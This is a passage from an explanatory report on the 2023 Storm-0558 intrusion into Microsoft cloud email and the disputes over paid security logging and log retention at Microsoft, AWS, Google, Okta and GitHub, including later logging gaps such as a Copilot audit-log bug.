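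No Microsoft system signed tokens for business mail with a consumer key, so any request using such a token had to be malicious. Analysts could search for these tokens across all of Microsoft's business and consumer systems, including for customers who had no detailed logs of their own. They no longer had to judge whether an address looked suspicious or an employee might be travelling. In its first disclosure, on 11 July, Microsoft (2023) put the number of affected organisations at approximately 25. The Board later put it at 22.

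The intruders kept trying to use the key after Microsoft had disabled it, and these failed attempts helped analysts to determine the scope of the attack. (The Board dates the disabling of the key to 24 June, but this can't be right if Microsoft only discovered the key's role on the 26th. Microsoft's own dates make more sense: it blocked the forged tokens from business webmail on 27 June, finished replacing the key on the 29th, and cut off the affected consumer accounts on 3 July.)

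Microsoft could have made some of this comparison before the intrusion. The Board found that Google records many of the credentials it issues in a database and can check whether a credential it receives is one it issued. A mail service with such a check can reject a forged token even if its signature is valid. Microsoft had a record of the tokens it had issued but, as far as the Board's account shows, nobody compared it with the tokens in use until a customer complained.

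The wrong key was excellent evidence that a request was malicious, but investigators had to use other evidence to identify who had made it.

### How investigators identified the group

Microsoft linked the intrusion to Storm-0558 before it knew about the stolen key. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Microsoft made the link after identifying servers associated with the group, while Microsoft wrote that it relied on the group's established techniques. The two explanations are compatible, since analysts commonly use both kinds of evidence.

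Much of the group's traffic passed through proxies that hid its origin. Microsoft identified these proxies by combining three details. When tested, each proxy gave a fingerprint, derived from how it set up encrypted connections, that matched a program called SoftEther. Each also presented an encryption certificate that expired on 31 December 2037, and the certificate's owner details did not contain the word "softether". Each detail is weak evidence alone, since many people use SoftEther for ordinary purposes, but the combination was distinctive enough for Microsoft to track the network. Microsoft published 30 proxy addresses and eight more for servers where the intruders ran a web page for using their tokens. Other organisations could search their own logs for these indicators of compromise, which are traces that point to a particular intrusion or intruder.

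Luck probably played a part. Microsoft told the Board that Storm-0558 had used better-hidden networks until a disruption apparently forced it onto servers that were easier to recognise.

On 21 June, five days after the alerts, US investigators obtained a disk image from one of the companies that had rented servers to the intruders. The company was in the United States, so the government could compel it through legal process. CISA and the FBI examined the image separately and learned about the group's attempts to break in and what it did afterwards. State had the best logs of any known victim and had already found 12 compromised accounts, but it needed this evidence from the intruders' end of the connection to find a thirteenth.

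In Lin's hypothetical example, the trail crosses several countries and each step depends on someone else's records. In the Microsoft case, the trail led next to a server in the investigators' own country, and they reached it during the attack. The intruders shut down the last of their token servers on 4 July, about a day after Microsoft finished cutting them off. An investigation that began a few months later might have found nothing on the disk.

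Microsoft had high confidence that Storm-0558 was a distinct group, but only moderate confidence that it was based in China. Part of its evidence was that the group mostly worked from Monday to Friday, 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Chinese time. These hours suggest China, but Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia are in the same time zone, and intruders can choose when they work. The group's targets are better evidence. It had previously gone after American and European diplomats and people connected with Taiwan and the Uyghurs, and in 2023 it read the mail of officials responsible for relations with China, shortly before Blinken's visit there.

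After the intrusion became public, Google's Threat Analysis Group linked "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558 to the people behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. It also linked the entity to the 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA. The theft of a signing key closely fits what the Aurora group had looked for earlier. That group had tried to find out where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it, and how the companies managed the keys for login cookies.

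The Board didn't publish Google's evidence or explain what the "entity" was. It could be a person, a company or a server, and each would support a very different conclusion. In its executive summary, the Board goes further and says that industry linked Storm-0558 itself to both older attacks, but the weaker version seems safer.

The attribution to a tracked group looks solid, and the group's affiliation with the Chinese state is very plausible. Neither Microsoft nor the Board publicly named a person or a government unit. This roughly fits Rid and Buchanan's account, in which uncertainty grows at each step from the technical facts to the question of who is responsible.

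### When the intrusion began

Microsoft gave 15 May 2023 as the start of the intrusion. The Board heard that it may have started earlier, because the date was based on logs that Microsoft normally kept for 30 days. State contacted Microsoft on 16 June, 30 days after 17 May. The published start date is therefore close to the earliest date those logs could have shown, which is a reason to doubt it.

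Some independent evidence supports the date. Microsoft first saw one of the group's token servers on 15 May, and in its logs for May it found that the first malicious activity came days after the group had set up its servers. An intrusion that had been running steadily for months would probably have left activity throughout the surviving logs.

But Microsoft also wrote that the group had "shifted" to the token servers, which implies that it had used something else before. The first proxy on Microsoft's list dates from 9 March. The group may have been using the proxies for other things or just preparing, so this date doesn't prove that anyone was reading mail in March. However, the mail system had been accepting the wrong kind of key since 2022, so the group could in principle have used the key against business mailboxes at any time after that. Personal accounts were vulnerable from the day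 it got the key.

It is therefore best to treat 15 May as the latest plausible start and the dwell time of about a month as a minimum. Microsoft also doesn't know when Storm-0558 discovered that the consumer key worked on business accounts, but speculated that the group found out by trial and error.

### How the key was stolen

Investigators identified Storm-0558 within weeks but never established how it got the key. The evidence of how the group used the key was recent, and several organisations held parts of it: the State Department had its mail logs, the hosting company had a disk, and Google had its files on older attacks. Any evidence of how the group obtained the key would probably be in Microsoft's systems and might be years old.

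Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen. Some were far-fetched, such as a quantum computer able to break the encryption, or an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it in 2016. For each one, a team tried to show how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect another such theft. Nine months after the discovery of the intrusion, the work was still going on.

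The most promising lead was an earlier break-in. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account, the group captured an authentication token and used it to enter Microsoft's network as that employee. The intrusion lasted from April to August 2021, and the group looked at internal documents about identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud.

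The group therefore had an opportunity to steal the key and was interested in the relevant subject. But Microsoft had no direct evidence connecting the 2021 intrusion to the key. It told the Board that the two were probably linked because the 2021 intrusion was the only other known intrusion by Storm-0558 into its network. If Microsoft kept its logs too briefly to show the theft of its most sensitive kind of key, they could also have missed another intrusion, which weakens the argument.

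On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an apparent explanation of how the group had obtained the key. It said that its consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory. The snapshot should have excluded the key, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the exact timing of events) had let it in. Staff then moved the snapshot from the isolated signing environment to a debugging environment on the corporate network, and Microsoft's scans did not detect the key. The engineer's compromised account had access to that debugging environment. Microsoft had no logs of the group taking the file, "due to log retention policies", but called this the most probable way the group had obtained the key.

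Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key, although its published account was detailed and coherent and each step was possible. It told the Board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that the account was inaccurate. It didn't correct the page until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

In the correction, Microsoft said that it had found no crash dump containing the key. The race condition had affected only whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether it could contain the key. The rules at the time did not forbid moving dumps out, though this was not the standard practice that the original account had implied. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that staff mistakes had let key material out of the signing environment, and that the group had then reached it through the engineer's account.

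Microsoft had told the Board early in the review that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, and it seems right. A customer who read the September version would have concluded that Microsoft had found the weakness and fixed it, but nobody can be sure the route is closed without knowing how the key got out. The Board also said that Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump more likely than other explanations, which is hard to reconcile with the leading hypothesis in the correction. Perhaps Microsoft still thought the key had probably leaked through the debugging environment, but no longer favoured a crash dump as the way it got there.

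Because logs were missing, Microsoft could not confirm its explanation of how the key could have been stolen. The missing logs also made a wrong explanation easier to believe, because the lack of any record of the theft no longer counted against it. A complete log of files leaving the debugging environment could have shown that the group took a particular crash dump, or that it took none.

The Board also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys or sensitive data. Microsoft was confident, from its logs and from tracking the group, that the intruders had accessed only email. But the cloud security company Wiz found that the stolen key could have signed tokens for many other types of application, and customers had few ways to check for themselves.

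No later explanation seems to have emerged. In June 2024 the leader of the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2024) said it was still unknown how the group had accessed the key. The following April, Microsoft wrote in *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report on its security reforms, that it had moved its signing keys into specialised secure hardware and taken other measures against the attack routes "we suspect the actor used" in 2023.

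The same report mentions a new internal logging standard with a minimum retention period of two years. If that standard had applied in 2021, Microsoft's logs would have reached back to late June 2021 when it discovered the forgery on 26 June 2023. They would have covered roughly the second half of the engineer's compromise, but not the April crash. The Board wanted logs for keys kept longer, for at least a key's whole active life. Microsoft's July 2026 announcement of a later progress report, *Securing our future* (2026), listed progress on phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, network isolation and quantum-safe encryption but did not mention the theft.

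## The dispute over Microsoft's paid logging

In the summer of 2023, an organisation's Microsoft licence largely determined whether it could find out which emails Storm-0558 had opened. Microsoft's mistakes had made the break-in possible, so critics objected that the company was charging customers for the evidence they needed to investigate it.

### What each licence included

Microsoft sold its office software to large organisations mainly in two packages, E3 and the more expensive E5, with government versions called G3 and G5. E3 came with standard auditing and E5 with premium auditing. Both logged thousands of kinds of action by users and administrators, but only premium customers got MailItemsAccessed and more than 30 other types of log data, according to *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, the July 2023 post in which Microsoft announced that it would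 change this. The extra events included a record of each message sent from an account and the search terms users entered in a mailbox or SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service.

Microsoft kept standard customers' records for 90 days. It kept premium customers' records of mail, documents and logins for a year, and sold an add-on that extended this to ten years.

At US list prices in 2023, E3 cost $36 per user per month and E5 cost $57, a difference of $252 a year for each employee. That difference overstates the price of the logs, because E5 also included many other products. Redress Compliance, a licensing consultancy, gives a 2026 list price of $12 per user per month for an add-on to E3 that includes premium auditing. At that price, the add-on would cost an organisation with 1,000 employees $144,000 a year.

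The missing log events harmed the victims of Storm-0558 more than the shorter retention did. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion on 23 June 2023, 17 days after the first known access to its mail. If Microsoft had recorded email access for standard customers and kept the records for only 90 days, Commerce would still have had entries for the whole known intrusion.

Retention mattered more for anyone who wanted to check logs as far back as the possible theft of the key. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), said Microsoft was telling customers to examine their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. He estimated that E3 customers could no longer see anything from before June 2023, and that E5 customers could look back only to September 2022. Even customers who had paid for premium auditing were therefore missing 17 months of logs, unless they had arranged longer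 storage or had been copying their logs elsewhere since 2021.

### The objections to charging

The US government had objected to paid logging before the intrusion. In November 2022, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, argued that big technology companies should not charge extra for event logs, according to Nextgov's *CISA Director* (2022). CISA wrote in a July 2023 press release that, over several years, its teams had identified several logs that were critical for detecting and preventing attacks but cost extra under Microsoft's basic enterprise licence.

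Criticism grew once the public learned that the State Department had found the intruders in a log that most other victims didn't have. A senior CISA official criticised the premium charge on a call with reporters, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft set to expand access to detailed logs*, and many security experts agreed. SecurityWeek reported that customers without E5 or G5 licences complained of having "zero visibility" when they tried to investigate.

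Eric Goldstein, then responsible for cybersecurity at CISA, explained the agency's reasoning in *When Tech Vendors Make Important Logging Info Available for Free, Everyone Wins*. He wrote that charging more for necessary logs would leave organisations unable to investigate intrusions properly and might let attackers succeed to a dangerous degree. He also pointed out that the State Department's logs had helped Microsoft and CISA identify other victims. A customer's logs can therefore benefit people who did not pay for them, which is a reason to expect customers to buy too few.

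Senator Ron Wyden (2023) wrote to CISA, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on 27 July 2023, asking them to hold Microsoft responsible for negligence, mainly in how it had handled the signing key. He is often grouped with the critics of Microsoft's paid logging, but his letter did not mention the price of logs. His complaint about logging concerned an earlier Russian campaign, the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020. Wyden wrote that after those intrusions Microsoft blamed customers for using the default log settings that Microsoft itself had chosen, and then used the incident to promote its cloud service. He put the company's revenue from cloud security at more than $20 billion a year.

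Wyden's point about defaults matters to the dispute over price because a free log does little for a customer who doesn't know it is switched off.

### The case for charging

Logs cost money to store and process, and records of every email someone opens are especially numerous. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), a guide to the events that Microsoft later made free, warns that they could increase log volume up to tenfold. An organisation that had been copying 20 GB a day into its own analysis platform might have to pay for 200 GB. CISA told federal agencies that neither it nor the White House budget office would cover the extra cost. Microsoft also argued that customers differ in where they want to save their logs, how they analyse them and how long they keep them, which is a reason to offer a choice.

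These are mostly the costs of copying and analysing logs. If a customer leaves its logs in Microsoft's own system, Microsoft pays to store them. It can presumably recover this cost through its general prices, so customers who never look at their logs would help pay for those who do. That seems acceptable, because hardly any customers know in advance whether they will need their logs.

Microsoft may already have been paying part of this cost. According to CISA, the company identified the victims by searching MailItemsAccessed events for unexpected application identifiers. But the Cyber Safety Review Board found that few if any of the other victims had premium logging, and that Microsoft had never collected these events for Commerce. Both accounts are hard to accept unless Microsoft's internal logs contained something similar. If they did, giving customers a version of those records would have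 cost Microsoft less than creating new ones.

Another argument is that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in any depth. This is a good reason to doubt that free logs would have led many more victims to detect the intrusion themselves. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the logs would have helped victims reconstruct what happened, because an unread log becomes useful once someone else reports the intrusion. Microsoft told Commerce about the intruders, and Commerce then needed to look up what they had opened.

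State also needed its own detection rules to find the intruders. But once it had found the suspicious pattern, other organisations could search for it without repeating the work, provided they had the necessary records. CISA told federal agencies to look for MailItemsAccessed entries with irregular application identifiers, which only agencies with G5 logging could do.

The strongest reason to treat the record differently from the services built on it is that only Microsoft can record who opened a mailbox on its service, and it can't do so afterwards. A victim can hire analysts from many competing companies after an intrusion. It has to arrange long storage beforehand, but it can export its logs and keep them wherever it likes. The arguments about cost and expertise therefore justify charging for analysis and long storage, but not for the record itself or for keeping it long enough to be useful.

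Microsoft's conflict of interest strengthens this conclusion. A customer without the log has to accept the provider's account of its own failure, and the first date Microsoft gave Commerce was wrong.

### Microsoft's concession

On 19 July 2023, eight days after it disclosed the intrusion, Microsoft agreed to give standard customers detailed logs of email access and the other premium log types at no extra cost. It also doubled their default log retention from 90 to 180 days. Easterly said in the announcement that CISA had been working with Microsoft on this for over a year. The intrusion and the criticism that followed probably hastened a change already under discussion, though it's hard to know whether Microsoft would have offered as much without them.

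The rollout ran from September 2023 to June 2024. According to Microsoft, the 180-day retention applied only to records created on or after 17 October 2023. Older records still expired after 90 days, so no standard customer could look back a full 180 days until mid-April 2024. Microsoft gave the new events to the Defense Department and federal agencies first, and CISA issued a guide for those agencies in February 2024. Commercial customers worldwide had access by May.

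MailItemsAccessed was the most important addition, but some of the others are useful too. The Send event records the subject line, attachment names and recipient-visible message identifier of each email sent from an account, which can show that an intruder has moved from reading mail to sending fraudulent messages. The two search events record the words someone typed, which can suggest what an intruder is after. Someone who searches a mailbox for "payroll" probably wants something different from someone who searches for an ambassador's name. But the mailbox search event covers only searches in Outlook and Microsoft's other mail apps, so an intruder who downloads mail with a script, as Storm-0558 did, would not normally trigger it.

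CISA also lists 15 events for Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service. Nine of them, including MessageRead, occur only when a program uses Graph, the interface through which software can fetch data from Microsoft's services. The log can therefore show which chat messages an intruder's script fetched through Graph, but it will have no MessageRead entries if the intruder scrolls through the conversations in the Teams app.

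### The Board's three recommendations on customer logs

By the time the Cyber Safety Review Board completed its report in March 2024, Microsoft had already promised most of what its critics wanted. The Board wanted the whole industry to follow, and made three recommendations about the logs that cloud customers receive:

- **Recommendation 4:** Cloud providers should stop selling detailed security logs as a paid extra. They should give every customer the information needed to "detect, prevent, or quantify an intrusion". The Board accepted that many customers would still need to buy analysis, from the provider or from someone else.
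- **Recommendation 10:** A task force led by CISA should define a minimum standard for default logging, and providers should adopt it. All access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider itself, should produce logs that the customer can see without additional charge. Providers should keep these logs for at least six months by default.
- **Recommendation 24:** FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for use by US federal agencies, should strengthen its logging requirements to cover access to sensitive business data, again including the provider's own access. It should also require providers to give customers these logs at no additional cost.

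Microsoft has largely adopted the fourth recommendation, and its 180-day retention period matches the minimum in the tenth. It still falls short of the standard that *all* access should be logged by default, as the search and Teams events show. In its 2023 announcement, Microsoft also did not promise to record its own staff's access to customer data, which the recommendation calls for. A customer might need those records to investigate an intruder who had taken over a Microsoft employee's account.

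Amazon and Google do not appear to have committed to the Board's standard. Their cloud platforms have long left most data-plane logging off by default, and customers who enable it may have to pay for the logs. FedRAMP does not seem to require providers to offer access logs for free as a condition of approval.

The task force, which CISA was supposed to lead, appears never to have produced a standard. The Department of Homeland Security disbanded the Board in January 2025, less than a year after the report. This did not formally end the task force, but it removed the body most likely to ask publicly about the task force's progress. CISA had earlier said it would make sure Microsoft kept its public security commitments, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Without a common standard, CISA had less basis for holding Amazon and Google to account.

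### CISA's guide to the new logs

In January 2025, CISA published a version of its federal guide for all organisations. It explains how to check that logging of the new events is turned on, how to copy the events into two analysis platforms (Splunk and Microsoft Sentinel), and how to use them in an investigation. CISA does not suggest alert thresholds, because normal activity differs too much between organisations. Customers still have to do much of the work that State's analysts had done themselves.

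The guide also shows how a customer can have the right licence and still lack the records. Microsoft switched on most of the new events automatically for E3, G3, E5 and G5 customers, but not the two search events. An administrator has to enable logging of mailbox searches user by user, and it covers only searches by the mailbox's owner, not those of an assistant or administrator with access to it. Once it is enabled, Microsoft no longer manages the default set of events logged for that owner, so the administrator has to enable by hand any useful event Microsoft later adds to the set.

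When CISA wrote the guide, several cheaper packages for small businesses included auditing, but it was off by default, although Microsoft planned to change this. CISA therefore recommends testing the logs, for example by searching for a particular user's recent MailItemsAccessed entries. Such a test can also reveal whether an intruder has switched logging off.

The logs can have another gap because Microsoft limits recording for busy mailboxes. CISA warns that if a mailbox generates more than 1,000 MailItemsAccessed records in less than 24 hours, Microsoft may stop recording these events for the next 24 hours. Microsoft says this affects fewer than 1% of mailboxes, so CISA sensibly suggests treating it as a possible sign of an intrusion. However, an intruder who triggers the limit could then read more mail without leaving these records.

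Copying the logs to another platform also caused problems. Agencies that tried the Splunk connection told CISA they had to reformat and tune the data before they could combine it with their other logs.

### What still requires a premium licence

According to Microsoft's May 2026 documentation, the main remaining differences are how long the company keeps the records and how quickly customers can download them.

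| | Standard, mid-2023 | Standard, 2026 | Premium, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to individual emails | Not recorded | Recorded | Recorded, with the email's sensitivity label |
| Default retention for mail, documents and logins | 90 days | 180 days | 1 year |
| Longest retention in Microsoft's audit log | 90 days | 180 days | 10 years, with a further add-on for each user |
| Customer can set its own retention periods | No | No | Yes |
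| Download speed for programs that collect logs | Baseline | Baseline | About twice the baseline |

Most of this is consistent with Microsoft charging for storage and convenience rather than for evidence. The exception is some details that Microsoft still records only for premium users. In Teams, these include whether someone entered a meeting from the lobby, and the AppAccessContext field, which CISA lists among those that can help to identify the tool an intruder used. An unfamiliar application identifier in the State Department's mail logs revealed Storm-0558, so it is odd to reserve this kind of detail for premium users.

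It is unclear whether standard customers receive the search events. CISA lists them among the logs that standard customers now get, but elsewhere calls them premium events. Its instructions for enabling them also include a check for an E5 licence or a suitable add-on. Microsoft still describes them as a premium feature, but it describes records of email access that way too, and standard customers have had those since 2024. A standard customer who wants search records should probably try to enable them and see whether any appear.

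Premium auditing applies to individual users, and Redress Compliance advises organisations to buy it only for those who need it. This could save a lot of money, but an organisation has to guess whose mailbox an intruder will choose. Ministers and chief executives are obvious targets, but Storm-0558 also read the mail of staff who were preparing a trip to Beijing, and an organisation might not have thought to include them.

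An organisation can't make up for a wrong guess by upgrading after an intrusion, because the new retention period applies only to records created after the change. Older records still expire on their original dates, so a standard customer that discovers an intruder should export its existing logs at once, before the earliest entries reach 180 days.

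## How long cloud services keep logs, and what they do not record

Microsoft's 180 days is fairly long for a cloud service. Okta, which companies use to manage their employees' logins, keeps records for 90 days, according to its *Workforce Identity Cloud Customer Data Retention Policy* (2025). AWS and Azure, the cloud platforms of Amazon and Microsoft, keep records of changes to a customer's account for the same period, according to *Working with CloudTrail event history* and *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. If a company uses several of these services, its records of a single intrusion will expire on different dates.

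The table gives the limits documented by Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud, Google, Okta and GitHub, which stores companies' source code. Entra is Microsoft's login service, and Workspace is Google's package of mail, documents and other office software. Providers change these limits, so the last column gives the date of the documentation checked. The GitHub figures are the oldest.

| Log | Default retention | Maximum | What extends it | Data-plane events | Version checked |
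|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 audit log | 180 days; 1 year for mail, documents and logins with an E5 licence | 10 years | E5 and a 10-year add-on | Mostly on | April 2026 |
| Entra sign-in and audit logs | 7 days (free) or 30 days (paid) | 30 days in Entra | Export to Azure storage | Requests through Graph are lost unless exported | May 2026 |
| Azure activity log | 90 days | 12 years | Export to a Log Analytics workspace | Off | May 2026 |
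| AWS CloudTrail event history | 90 days | 90 days | Nothing, but a separate export can keep events longer | Off, and never in event history | August 2026 |
| Google Cloud audit logs | 400 days for configuration changes; 30 days for most others | 3,650 days in a project's own log bucket | A longer setting on the bucket | Off, except for BigQuery | June and August 2026 |
| Google Workspace logs | 6 months for most; 30 days for email log search | Same as the default for most logs | Sharing the logs with Google Cloud, or another export | On for the main apps, though access depends on the subscription | July 2026 |
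| Okta System Log | 90 days | 90 days in Okta | Export | Not applicable: it covers logins and administration | October 2025 |
| GitHub enterprise audit log | 180 days; 7 days for Git events, such as copying a repository | Same as the default | Streaming to outside storage | Git events on; requests through the programming interface off | April 2024 |

Many of these periods are shorter than the time an intruder goes unnoticed. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median time before the victim noticed was 14 days. If an intruder copied source code on the first day, GitHub's record of the copying would have expired a week before then. For espionage, the median was 122 days, and by then the first day's entries would also be missing from the Entra, Azure, AWS and Okta logs. Most Microsoft 365 and Workspace records would survive, as would Google Cloud's records of configuration changes.

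The Microsoft 365 audit log keeps its own records of Entra activity, including logins, and Microsoft sets retention for this log and the Entra log separately. If a login is gone from the Entra log after 30 days, an investigator may still find it in the Microsoft 365 audit log five months after it happened, though perhaps with less detail.

How long Microsoft 365 keeps a record depends on the licence of the account that performed the action. Even if every employee has an E5 licence, Microsoft deletes the records of guest accounts after 180 days, including records of an intruder using a guest account. A company can also shorten its own retention by mistake, because a custom policy overrides Microsoft's default even when the custom period is shorter.

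### Logs of who read the data

By default, the three big cloud platforms keep control-plane logs, which can show who created a virtual machine two months ago. They keep very few data-plane logs, so a customer usually can't find out who read a file yesterday. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that Data Access logs can be very large, so Google leaves them off by default for every service except BigQuery, which is used to analyse large datasets. AWS charges extra to log data-plane events, and its *Logging data events* describes filters for recording only the events a customer wants.

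AWS's security guidance *WKLD.07* recommends turning on these events for any storage that holds sensitive or business-critical data. AWS leaves them off by default, and customers who turn them on pay for them. The default is defensible because the same storage service may also deliver millions of public images a day, and hardly anyone needs a record of each delivery. But customers have to know in advance which of their storage is sensitive, and someone has to remember the setting whenever a team creates more.

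Even with Data Access logs on, Google Cloud writes no audit entry when someone reads a resource that is open to the whole internet or to anyone with a Google account. Google says this protects users' identities. If a company accidentally makes a folder of customer records public, then for 400 days it can look up who changed the permission, but the audit log won't show who downloaded the records. Google's separate usage logs for storage might show this, if the company had enabled them.

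Google also records a placeholder instead of the address when a request comes from another customer's virtual machine on Google Cloud and that machine has no public address. The investigator usually still has the account name, because Google doesn't redact it for successful access except in a few services. But the address would have been the better lead if the intruder was using a stolen account, and presumably only Google can work out whose machine it was.

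A log can seem not to exist when an investigator lacks permission to see it. Google's ordinary log-viewing role doesn't cover Data Access logs, so an investigator with only that role may wrongly conclude that nobody enabled them.

Office services record more by default, although customers can't always see those records. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced that customers could see detailed Gmail records without the particular security tool they had previously needed, and could download them through a programming interface. Gmail events usually appear in Workspace logs within minutes, but the entry for a completed Takeout export, which copies a user's data out of Google's services, can take many days. An investigator who finds nothing at first should therefore search again the following week. Google says that in rare cases it may not report an event at all.

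### Built-in history and exported logs

A built-in history is the provider's own copy of the log, which the customer can search but whose retention period it cannot extend. The customer can also export logs by having them continuously copied to storage it controls, where it decides how long to keep them.

Built-in history is useful for a quick question about a recent event but awkward for an investigation. A search of AWS's event history covers one account in one Region (a geographical group of AWS data centres). It can filter on only one detail, such as a username, plus a time range. A company with 40 accounts in ten Regions would need 400 searches to look for one username everywhere. With exported logs, it could do this in one search and compare the results with its records from Okta or GitHub.

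AWS's built-in event history is immutable and separate from any export, so it still holds up to 90 days of control-plane events if an intruder stops the export. It is therefore best to have both the built-in history and an export.

Some events are available only through an export. Microsoft keeps its log of requests made through Graph only if the customer sends it to storage or an analysis tool. GitHub includes requests made through its programming interface only in the log stream it sends to outside storage, and only if the customer enables them. An investigator would want these logs after an intruder had used a script, but a customer who relies on the providers' websites will never see them.

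The US Defense Department requires Okta's logs to be exported for its own systems, because information in a single location is vulnerable to accidental deletion or alteration. The rule, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Okta Identity as a Service (IDaaS) Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025), is rated "high" severity. An inspector must confirm that an active stream is sending the logs elsewhere, or that an outside platform is collecting them.

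A copied log can expire before the original because Google Cloud applies the retention period of the destination bucket, whatever the type of log. If a company copies administrative logs, which are kept for 400 days, into a new bucket with the default settings, the copies last 30 days. The new bucket also won't store entries already older than its retention period, so a company that tries to save last year's logs there may save none of them. Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace* explains how to share Workspace logs with Google Cloud, where some could expire after 30 days instead of six months unless the customer sets a longer period.

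AWS closed CloudTrail Lake, its service for storing and searching audit logs, to new customers on 31 May 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change* describes two limitations. If they move to CloudWatch, the suggested replacement, records from before 2023 will not move with them. If they stay and their stores were set up for individual accounts rather than the whole organisation, Lake will not collect events from accounts they add later, which could leave those accounts with no long-term records.

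An organisation that runs the software on its own machines isn't bound by the provider's limits. For example, the owner of a self-hosted version of GitHub can choose a retention period and decide whether Git events appear in the log, according to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*. The owner also has to pay for the storage and make sure the logging works.

### Why switching on logging afterwards recovers nothing

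A service writes a log entry when an event happens, using details it has at that moment, such as the account, address and session. If logging is off, the service normally discards those details when the request ends, so switching it on later records only future requests. The Commerce Department ran into this problem in 2023.

Buying longer retention does not recover records that have already expired, in Entra or in the Microsoft 365 audit log. Suppose a company with the free version of Entra discovers on 20 March that an intruder first logged in on 1 March. It upgrades that afternoon, expecting 30 days of sign-in records. Microsoft warns that only data still within the free seven-day period is available, so the company's records begin on about 13 March and the first 12 days of the intrusion are missing.

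Once the company has exported its surviving entries, it is still worth turning on the logs that were off, because the intruder may come back or may never have left. The company can recover records of the missing period only if someone else, most likely the provider, kept them.

### The logs Microsoft lost in September 2024

A customer who has bought the right licence and enabled every log can still have gaps in the record. Late on 2 September 2024, a bug began to stop some monitoring programs inside Microsoft's cloud from sending log data to the company's central logging system. Techzine's *Microsoft bug crippled security logs* lists Entra, Microsoft Sentinel and Azure Virtual Desktop among the affected services, and Cybersecurity Dive adds Purview and Defender for Cloud. Customers use several of these products specifically to detect intruders.

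The gap lasted between 17 days and about a month, depending on the service and the source. Microsoft's notice to customers, quoted by Business Insider, gave the dates as 2 to 19 September. Techzine dates the fix to 30 September, and CISO2CISO, drawing on Microsoft's preliminary incident review, reports that some services had problems as late as 3 October. Microsoft described the data as "partially incomplete", which suggests that many entries got through, so Techzine's claim that security teams received no logs at all seems exaggerated.

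Microsoft found the bug on 5 September, three days after it began, according to a summary of the review by Ferreira, in *Multiple Services*. The company said it had contacted every affected customer, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and received no notice. Microsoft sent the notices through its administration pages, and Slashdot's *Microsoft Says It Lost Weeks of Security Logs* repeats Beaumont's observation that probably only a handful of administrators at each customer could open them. A security analyst could easily have searched the September logs, found nothing and not known that entries were missing.

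Microsoft said the failure was unrelated to any attack, and there is no sign that intruders took advantage of it. But the absence of a login record from those weeks is very weak evidence that there was no login. An alert for a sudden drop in log volume might have caught a large loss, but it would probably have missed a small one, because log volume varies a lot from day to day.

### Access that left no record

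In two cases from 2025, cloud services had ways of reading data that didn't write the log entry a customer would expect, even though the logging system was working.

The more serious one was a flaw in Entra, which Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema described in September 2025 in *One Token to rule them all*. Microsoft's services used undocumented tokens called actor tokens to act on behalf of users when communicating with each other. An old programming interface did not properly check which organisation these tokens came from, so someone with a token from their own test organisation could impersonate any user in another customer's organisation, including its most powerful administrators.

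Microsoft kept no log for customers of the creation of these tokens, and the old interface had no general log of requests. An intruder could have read a customer's list of users, their group memberships and its security settings without leaving an entry in that customer's logs. Changes, such as creating an account, did produce audit entries. These entries showed an unusual combination of an administrator's username and the name of a Microsoft service, and Mollema published a search for it. Once customers knew about the flaw, they could check for unauthorized changes as long as their logs went back far enough, but they could not check whether an intruder had read their data.

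Mollema reported the flaw in July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it within days. It doesn't seem to be publicly known how long the flaw had existed. Microsoft found no evidence of abuse in its internal telemetry, but customers can't tell how far back that telemetry went or whether it would have captured every misuse. They depend on what Microsoft tells them, as the Commerce Department did in 2023.

The second case concerned Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which can summarise a company's documents for its employees. In August 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, reported in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that employees who worded a request in a certain way could get a summary of a file without the audit log recording that Copilot had opened it. The log still showed that someone had used Copilot, but not which file was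 involved. This gap matters most when investigating an employee who plans to leave with the company's secrets, because that person already has permission to read the files and the audit log may be the only evidence.

Korman told Microsoft about the problem in July, and Microsoft fixed it in August. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had publicly described the same weakness a year earlier, so the gap lasted at least 12 months. Customers could have found it by testing Copilot and comparing the results with the log, but few would have thought to. According to Korman, the fix was automatic and Microsoft did not plan to tell customers about the problem. That policy is sensible for many bugs but not for a logging bug, because a fix can't restore the missing entries, and a company that had relied on those logs in an investigation needed to know that its conclusion might be wrong.

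### What only the provider can see

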